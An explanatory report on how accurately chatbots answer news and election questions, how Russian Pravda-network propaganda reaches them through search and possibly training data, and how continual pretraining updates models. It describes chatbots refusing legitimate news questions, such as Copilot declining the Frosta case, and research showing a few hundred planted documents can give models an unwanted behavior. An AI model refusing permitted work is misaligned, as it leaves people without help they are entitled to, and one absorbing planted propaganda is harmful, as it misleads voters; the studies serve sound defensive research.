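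Training models always to rely on the web page they find would create other errors. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article and said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. A BBC report gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The standard figure is 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles), and a model that gave this figure lost a point for contradicting the article.

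The better rule is to compare dates. Suppose a model's training ended in mid-2024, when Olaf Scholz was Germany's chancellor. The model should trust a June 2025 page that names Friedrich Merz over what it learned in training, because the page is newer, but it should not do the same for a 2020 page that names Angela Merkel. The hardest case is a 2023 page that names Scholz. The page agrees with what the model learned, so the answer looks well supported, but both sources predate the change of government. If a search for who holds an office now returns only pages from before the training cutoff, those pages can't show whether the office has changed hands since then, so the model should search again or say how old its information is.

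### The main studies

The BBC/EBU study covers the most countries and languages. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Some broadcasters added questions about local news, which brought the total to 3,113. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and handling of opinion.

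The best-known result is that 45% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem. That figure includes problems other than inaccuracy. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the average a great deal, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three chatbots were between 30% and 37%. Each question also asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users never request, and this gave the chatbots an extra way to fail. The journalists who judged the answers were well placed to spot misquotations of their own reporting, but they weren't neutral judges of how serious those were, because they work for organisations that are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their content.

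Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported worse results in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about subjects including politics, health care and foreign affairs. According to Bloomberg's report on the study, carried by The Straits Times as *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. Forum AI counts these citations as failures, although a Chinese state outlet can be the right source for Beijing's official position.

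Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter post by one of Forum AI's experts, describes the more than 12,500 answers as "expert-judged", which may just mean that experts helped to design the grader. Bloomberg's report doesn't say how often the model's grades matched those of human experts, so it is hard to know how many of the 36% a careful person would also have marked as errors. Forum AI also sells evaluations, so it gains from showing that chatbots need them.

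Of the tests published before the midterms, ISD's has the most fully documented method. For each of ten states, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 questions about voting procedure and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. In June 2026 they put every question to six models in both English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. They compiled correct answers to the procedural questions from official sources. An AI model compared each response with those answers, and then seven analysts coded the responses by hand.

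In English, 71% of the procedural answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark were all between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall figure dropped to 55%, mostly because the answers left out more. The models did much better with false claims, rejecting them in 91% of English answers and endorsing them in 1%.

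Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots in October. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline or a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four, and ChatGPT on one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

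Forum AI ran another study, of eight models, for the midterms. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, almost 40% of answers about the election had at least one factual error, and the chatbots did worse on voting logistics than on candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, which is a week after the real deadline.

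The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how chatbots handle conspiracy theories about elections. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), the center's vice president, Lawrence Norden, says that every chatbot disputed every theory, even when the researchers kept pushing. But half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Many of the broken links pointed to pages that the federal government had taken down.

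| Study | When tested | What the answers were about | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | May–June 2025 | World news | Journalists | 45% with a significant problem of any kind; 20% with one of accuracy |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Same-day news, multiple choice | Answer key | 12% wrong |
| Forum AI, in The Straits Times | Published May 2026 | Elections | Forum AI's own model | Nearly 36% with at least one factual error |
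| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting procedure, in English | Analysts, after an AI first pass | 12% outdated or wrong; 16% incomplete |
| IFPG, in NPR | October 2026 | Voting logistics | IFPG's researchers | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |

### Why the error rates differ so much

Some of the variation comes from counting errors per answer. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, while a written answer about a candidate may contain ten or more. If a model gets each fact right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n facts is 1 − pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per fact, this chance is 5% for one fact, 23% for five and 40% for ten. So a chatbot that scores 95% on Suzgun and colleagues' questions could have an error in 40% of its ten-fact answers with the same accuracy per fact. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the figure somewhat,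 but longer answers would still look worse on this measure.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as failure. Forum AI reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. An answer could be correct in every detail and still fail for leaning towards one party or citing a state-controlled outlet. The same study found an error rate of 36%, so quoting the 90% as an error rate more than doubles it.

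Question format also has a large effect on accuracy. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 87% with options and about 71% without. People don't give chatbots a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to what they would experience.

Researchers also choose questions for different reasons, and the choice affects the results. In the BBC/EBU study, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, so their results are probably worse than those from a national sample would be.

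Rankings from one study often don't hold in another. Grok 4 came second on BBC news with 95.0%, but Grok made the most errors in Forum AI's May study. GPT-5 came fifth of six on BBC news with 85.0%, while its successor GPT-5.5 came first on voting rules. The newer version may be better, but the sources also differ, because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site and election offices want people to read theirs. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%, so a test built on BBC stories partly measures which models can access the BBC's site.

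The safest comparisons change one thing within a single study, such as whether search is on, whether the questions are in English or Spanish, or whether options are given. Comparing models within one study is also fair if the gap is large enough. Each model in the ISD test answered 150 procedural questions in English, so the margin of error is about 5 points either way for GPT-5.5's 89% and 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6's 64%. The gap between those two is real, but the one between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which scored 84%, could be chance, especially as the researchers asked each question only once.

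Chatbots' answers about the news have probably improved somewhat, but it is unclear by how much. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in December 2024 and 37% about six months later. The second round was easier because it had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, but it was also harder because it used free versions of the chatbots, while the first had used some paid ones. The rise from 36% to almost 40% between Forum AI's two studies is not evidence of a trend, because the second covered twice as many models.

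Of the separate studies, ISD's and IFPG's agree most closely. They found that 12% and 13.9% of answers to practical questions about voting in 2026 were outdated or wrong, although different researchers ran them in different months with different mixes of chatbots. Roughly one answer in eight is therefore a reasonable estimate for this kind of question, but the rate varies widely between products.

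Developers object that such tests often use an API, the interface programmers use to reach a model, which can bypass safeguards in the consumer product. Anthropic raised this objection with NPR about the IFPG study. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them similar. That weakens the objection in this case, although IFPG described the comparison as an internal study. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for five of their six models.

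### Answer from memory, search, or decline?

A developer can have its chatbot answer election questions using only what it learned in training, search the web, or decline and send the user to an official source.

A model that answers from its weights, without searching, responds quickly and can't be misled by a web page it finds. This works for facts that rarely change, such as how many senators each state has, but fails for deadlines and procedures, which legislatures and courts keep revising. In January 2024, before search was common in these products, election officials and other experts tested five models for AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024). Half of the answers were rated inaccurate by a majority of the testers. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes Gemini replying that there was no voting precinct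 in a Philadelphia postcode where thousands of people live. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that it didn't train its model often enough to give current information about specific elections.

Models now usually search the web to answer questions about the news, and some developers also supply selected sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes partnerships to direct people to reliable voting information, and live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. With a direct feed of results, the model doesn't have to word a query or choose among pages, the steps where most errors arise. De la Fuente and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both work with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that provides voting information, and that their June test may have come too early to show the full effect. Google told AFP that it has strict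 quality protections for election topics, and Microsoft told NPR that it has improved Copilot's answers. The October results suggest that these measures don't yet work equally well everywhere.

This policy harms people who trust a wrong answer. Someone who believes a registration deadline is a week later than it is has no reason to check, and may lose their vote. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models often stated conditional or recently changed rules with full confidence. Sending users to the official page would limit the harm. But the nonprofit States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that chatbots pointed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

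Chatbots declined to answer questions about the news more often two years ago. In 2024 Anthropic planned to redirect election questions to TurboVote, a voting guide from Democracy Works, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots left 31% of its test prompts about the news unanswered in August 2024 and answered all of them a year later. In the BBC/EBU study, chatbots refused 17 of 3,113 questions.

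People lose useful help when a chatbot refuses to discuss news or politics. Copilot refused to discuss the Frosta case with the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, although the case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients in a small town, was one of the biggest news stories in Norway. The BBC/EBU guide for developers lists refusing legitimate news questions as an error. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT two months before the midterms. ChatGPT had once replied "I can't help you with that" when he brought up politics. This time it told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but it compared candidates by the criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that the press barely covers.

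Refusing to recommend a candidate is a much narrower policy than refusing to discuss the election, and not all chatbots follow it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when a Los Angeles voter asked Claude for help with voting strategically, it advised her to choose the mayor, Karen Bass, over another candidate.

Whether declining to answer protects voters depends on what they do next. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot how and when to register, about 59 would get a potentially misleading answer at IFPG's average rate. If the chatbot instead declines and links to the election office, and more than 59 people give up without clicking, more people will lack correct information than if it had answered. A wrong date is arguably worse than none, since someone without a date may still look for one, so declining could be better even if somewhat more than 59 gave up. For a chatbot with Claude's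 error rate in that study, the threshold would be higher. People who leave may also turn to a less reliable source. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than the first page of search engine results.

Sending people to an official source makes the most sense for dates, polling places and identification rules, because Forum AI found the most errors there and election offices publish the correct answers. A chatbot can still explain the procedure, as long as it takes the date from the official page and links to it. But election offices don't publish comparisons of two candidates for county commissioner. If a chatbot declines to compare them, the voter is left with the candidates' own websites and whatever the local paper has printed. An answer from a web search that clearly shows its sources and their dates will usually serve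 the voter better.

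## Does propaganda written for AI systems get into their answers?

Text that propagandists plant online reaches chatbots' answers, mainly through web search, and mainly when a question is very narrow or already assumes the false claim. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In spring 2025, one audit found that 33% of answers repeated a false claim and another found 5%, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions they asked. Researchers still largely don't know whether planted text has also changed what models learn in training.

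### Two routes and the data void

Planted text can influence a model's answers through its context or its weights. It enters the context when someone publishes a page, a search engine indexes it, and a model that looks up the subject gets it along with other results. This can work on the day of publication, but the chatbot's operator can stop it by blocking the site.

Propaganda takes months to reach a model's weights. A crawler has to copy the page it appears on, the copy has to get past the developer's filters, and training has to make the propaganda's claim likely enough to turn up in answers. If all that happens, the model can repeat the claim even with search switched off.

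Search results are easiest to influence in a data void, a subject with so little reliable text that a search returns mostly poor sources. Suppose a network publishes 50 copies of a false story, and a search tool picks ten pages at random from everything on the subject. If there are 500 reliable pages, an average of about one of the ten will be a copy of the false story, but if there are only two, more than nine will be. Real search engines favor trusted sites, which helps, but only if those sites have covered the subject.

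Invented stories often fall into data voids, where there is little reliable coverage, because journalists rarely deny a claim they haven't heard. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots, among other things, whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. Many outlets have debunked the general story about American biological weapons, but the researchers chose details too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked. Breaking news can also lack reliable coverage at first.

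### A network with few readers

The Pravda ("truth" in Russian) network is a group of about 150 websites that started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers it.

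Few people read these sites. NewsGuard cites estimates that one of the English-language sites gets 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Yet the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that this material was probably flooding the training data of language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

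Some propagandists do want to influence AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard doesn't claim that he runs the Pravda network, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Millions of unread articles could be an attempt to influence AI systems or the work of a contractor paid by volume.

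### A third of answers, or one in twenty

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. One false claim was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. When NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots explained the ban as if it were real.

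NewsGuard's results are too limited to support its conclusion that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. The chatbots linked to 92 of the network's articles, in 56 answers. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those didn't link to the network. Some of these are explained by the fact that two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources, but the chatbots could also have found the claims on the sites the network copies from.

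Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025 and published it that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to the Pravda network, but only four of those used the links to support a false claim. Most of the rest called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, though ten presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

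They argue that the links reflect data voids and not successful grooming. Their questions fell into three groups, and the links were spread very unevenly across them:

- Three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no links to the network in 96 answers.
- Five questions adapted from NewsGuard's audit produced 14 links in 160 answers, or 9%.
- Five narrow questions modeled on Pravda stories produced 20 links in 160 answers, or 12.5%.

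All 20 links in the last group came from Copilot, which answered those questions 40 times. It therefore cited the network in half of its answers to narrow questions, compared with an average of 8% across the whole study. Someone who asks broad questions would probably never see a Pravda link, but a Copilot user trying to check one of these stories would have a good chance of being shown the site that spread it.

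Alyukov and colleagues reason that a network trying to exploit voids, or subjects with little other coverage, would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything. That is decent evidence about its operators' intentions, but it matters less to the user, because a network that publishes on every subject will fill voids whether or not its operators mean it to. An article in the online journal Riddle similarly argues that the two sets of results are compatible because propaganda does best in voids.

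The questions were also worded differently. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or deliberately sought misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes-or-no questions. Suzgun and colleagues' false-premise tests showed that such differences matter. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and for counting answers as misinformation even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. The last objection seems only partly fair. NewsGuard's stated rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation, but as misinformation if it repeats the claim with just a note of caution. As for the unpublished prompts, NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says it has given researchers "fresher" claims and prompts on request, which lets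 them look for the same weakness but not rerun the same audit.

The voids may also have narrowed over time. NewsGuard's report, a widely cited page debunking several of these claims, had been online for almost seven weeks when Alyukov and colleagues reused five of them. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes trying two of the claims again that November. ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers. The article acknowledges that this check was informal, but the result is what one would expect once reliable pages exist.

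### The same chatbots with different questions

ISD, which also ran the study of voting questions, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and collected 300 answers (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). The questions covered five subjects, each worded in a neutral, a biased and a malicious version. On refugees, the neutral version asked how European states support Ukrainians, and the malicious one asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

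Overall, 18% of answers cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state, such as RT or a site tied to Russian intelligence. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The chatbots and subjects were the same for each wording, so a study with only neutral questions would have reported less than half the rate of one with only malicious questions. With about 100 answers for each wording, the gap between 11% and 24% is probably real, but the gap between 11% and 18% could be due to chance.

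These figures are counts of citations, not false statements, so they can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33%. As with Forum AI's count of state-controlled outlets, some of the citations may be appropriate. Only two of the links came from the Pravda network. That fits Alyukov and colleagues' results, because war crimes, NATO and peace talks get plenty of other coverage.

Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies either block Russian state sources or label them clearly. Blocking is quick, but it misses copies on other sites. In Italian, Spanish and German conversations, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, each time from an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. NewsGuard says blocking has a similar weakness against the Pravda network, which keeps adding new domains.

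### Chatbots and search engines in 2026

NPR and NewsGuard ran a newer test in mid-July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025, and wrote one neutral question and one leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access, while NPR collected results from four search engines.

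On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

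NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if its answer did nothing to challenge the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated it. This standard favored search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass, even though the user would still have had to choose it.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That fixes those queries but may not help with new false stories.

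Some answers contained a correction that a reader could easily miss. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published it, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks. Counting every answer that included the truth somewhere would have produced a higher success rate.

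| Study | Questions | Answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign version | 450 | Answers repeating the claim | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, from broad to very narrow | 416 | Answers supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine, in three wordings | 300 | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
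| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories, each in a neutral and a leading version | 180 | Answers that did not clearly debunk the story | About 25% |

The share of debunks rose from 48% in March 2025 to about 75% in July 2026. Some of that rise may be progress, but the 2026 test had no malign prompts, covered six chatbots instead of ten and used different stories. Google objected that even the 2026 questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the failure rate as the rate for everyday questions, though people do ask leading questions after seeing a false story and believing it.

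There is also a bias in the opposite direction. NewsGuard's researchers had written a fact-check of every story in the 2026 test, so none was as obscure as a claim nobody has investigated. Falsehoods that someone has already caught are the easiest for researchers to test and the most likely to have a correction. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

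Users can reduce the risk by asking whether something happened instead of why it happened. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, also recommends asking the chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources after its first answer. He finds that the second answer is usually better.

### Has planted text changed the models themselves?

The clearest examples in these audits suggest that chatbots found the propaganda through search. One chatbot that told NewsGuard about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. That article was almost certainly too new to be in any tested model's training data.

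In Alyukov and colleagues' study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to the Pravda network. It could have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. Links can show which sources a search found, but a model gives no link for something it learned in training, so the study's evidence against grooming is much stronger for search than for training.

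*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looks at training data more directly, through a search of the Common Crawl web archive. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. But each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

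An archived page doesn't necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 RT article that told a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test recovered nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most Pravda articles are newer than the model's December 2023 cutoff, so DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had absorbed them.

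DFRLab nonetheless expects the archived Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its evidence doesn't show that they will. The RT result shows only that the article's text was in the training data. A model that can recite an article won't necessarily present its claims as true when asked about them.

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred malicious documents in the training data could give models of very different sizes a simple unwanted behavior. They left open whether this holds for larger models or more complex behaviors. Getting a model to repeat a political claim as fact is also a different task, because its training data will often include reports that contradict the claim.

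Developers can remove known propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages, describes filtering out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Such a filter would miss claims that had spread to other sites. Many developers train on Wikipedia, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia articles have cited the network's pages.

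To measure the network's effect on training, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without, and compare their answers. None of these studies did this, and few outsiders could afford to do it with a large model. Testing a finished model with search switched off would be cheaper, but if the model repeated a false claim, it might have learned it from RT or another source the network copies.

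Corrections can enter the training data in the same way. Wack and other researchers found that training a model on fact-checking articles may greatly improve its answers about false stories. A developer that filtered out all political news to avoid propaganda would lose those articles too.

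## What changes when news is trained into the model?

Continual pretraining, the further training of an existing model on newer text, usually improves its answers about recent events. In the best tests, the model loses little of its earlier knowledge. But when people argue against a fact, the model is much more likely to keep using it if it was learned in training than if it appears only in the context. The model also stops mentioning where the fact came from. A false report therefore does more harm when it is trained into the model than when it appears in a search result.

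### From new text to a new version

Continual pretraining works like the original training, except that it starts from a finished set of weights. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models this way. A developer goes through roughly the same steps:

1. Collect text from after the cutoff. For most of the models they used releases of the web archive Common Crawl from March 2024 to June 2025.
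2. Filter it. They used FineWeb-Edu, a cleaned version of the archive that scores each page by how much a reader could learn from it. The best pages came to 6 billion tokens, and a looser selection came to 40 billion.
3. Mix in old text, so that training also reinforces what the model already knows. They didn't need to add any, because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in these releases had appeared in earlier ones.
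4. Train. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose from zero over the first 500 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak.
5. Restore the assistant's behavior, since this training produces a text predictor. They trained two of the models on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers of which one was better (direct preference optimization).

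Step 3 is the usual defense against forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills. Researchers call the old text replay, and write the quantity that training reduces as a weighted sum:

L = L_new + λ · L_old

L_new is the average prediction error on new text, L_old is the average on old text, and λ sets how much the old text counts. If a share α of the training tokens is new, λ is (1 − α)/α, so λ = 1 for an even mix.

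A simplified example shows what λ does. Suppose that after the words "The chancellor of Germany is", the new text always continues with "Merz" and the old text with "Scholz". Let the model give "Merz" probability p and "Scholz" probability 1 − p. The error on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so L_new = −log p and L_old = −log(1 − p). The total is smallest when p = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Probability of "Merz" | Error on new text | Error on old text |
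|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | Unlimited |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 |

With λ = 0, the model loses the old answer completely, while with λ = 3 it still names the former chancellor three times out of four. Here the developer wants the model to forget the old answer, at least for questions about the present, but the formula does not distinguish an outdated officeholder from a lasting fact of history. If the sentences began with their dates, the model could learn both answers without conflict, provided it had room to store them.

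### Eleven years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated a developer who updates a model every month for eleven years. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) on 110 billion tokens of web text from May 2013. Then they trained it on the next 113 releases of Common Crawl, one at a time, up to July 2024. In the larger runs, each update used about 3 billion tokens.

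For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the text available at its cutoff date, with cutoffs roughly two years apart. Together these took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times the 440 billion used for the updated model.

The test used web pages kept out of training. The table gives each approach's perplexity as a percentage relative to a model trained from scratch on all months up to July 2024. Lower perplexity is better.

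| Training text | Perplexity on older months | Perplexity on the current month |
|---|---|---|
| New month only | 8.5% higher | 1.1% lower |
| Half new, half old | 0.7% higher | 0.7% higher |
| Equal shares of every month so far | 0.1% higher | 4.5% higher |
| Retraining about every two years | 0.3% lower | 3.8% higher |

Without replaying older text, the model learned each new month well but forgot a lot. Giving every month an equal share of the training text almost eliminated forgetting, but by the end the newest month made up less than 1% of the mix. Splitting the text evenly between new and older months sacrificed little learning or memory. It also gave better results on current text than periodic retraining, because a model retrained every two years is out of date for most of that time. When Li and colleagues also lowered the peak learning rate from month to month, the updated model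 did nearly as well on older text as the periodically retrained models.

On pages from news sites, replay with the even mix reduced perplexity on older news from 7.4% to 0.5% above the reference, while results for current news were practically the same with and without replay.

Replay doesn't suit every subject. For NumPy, a programming library with roots in 1995, the even mix improved predictions of the current documentation. For PyTorch, which dates from 2016, the same mix made predictions worse, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Political news probably combines material that changes slowly, such as how a parliament passes a law, with material that can change overnight, such as the list of ministers, so a single replay share is unlikely to be best for both.

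The updated models often predicted facts from Wikipedia best after training on web text from several years later. This fits the earlier point that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A developer who trains on the first month's coverage of an event therefore gets only part of what the web will eventually contain about it.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers. Li and colleagues looked for tests based on accuracy, but the results were too noisy with models of this size. They also didn't turn these models into assistants.

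### Questions from the daily news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduces Daily Oracle, a test made of questions about the news. A language model writes true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from six articles a day, taken from outlets such as CNN and NPR. One question asks whether a US House committee would vote unanimously by March 2024 for a bill that could ban TikTok, which it did. The questions test a model's memory of events before its cutoff and its ability to forecast later ones.

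The published results use 31,510 questions covering 2020 to 2024. Over that period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where it would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and almost 19% a year after it.

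Supplying news articles from before the event helped in many cases but did not stop the decline. Dai and colleagues then gave the models the article that contained the answer. Accuracy was close to 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of the world were out of date, and that search alone can't replace continual pretraining.

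This is plausible, but the questions may also have become harder. Language models wrote them, and the researchers switched to newer models for the last months of 2024. Testing human readers on each year's questions would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, the remaining loss is much smaller than the gain from having the right article.

Öncel and colleagues used Daily Oracle to test whether continual pretraining helps. For each question they checked whether the original model and the updated one had answered correctly, so they could count gains and losses separately. These are the results for multiple-choice questions, as shares of all questions in each group:

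| Model | Later events: wrong before, right after | Later events: right before, wrong after | Earlier events: wrong before, right after | Earlier events: right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.8% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 2.4% | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6.2% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
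| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

All six models gained more correct answers than they lost on questions about events after their original cutoff. On earlier events, four had a net gain and two had a slight net loss. These totals support Öncel and colleagues' conclusion that updating a model on realistic web text doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting, but they don't show how many individual answers changed. OLMo 2 7B went from right to wrong on 5.7% of the questions about earlier events. Some of these may be facts it lost and others guesses that came out differently, and the test can't distinguish them.

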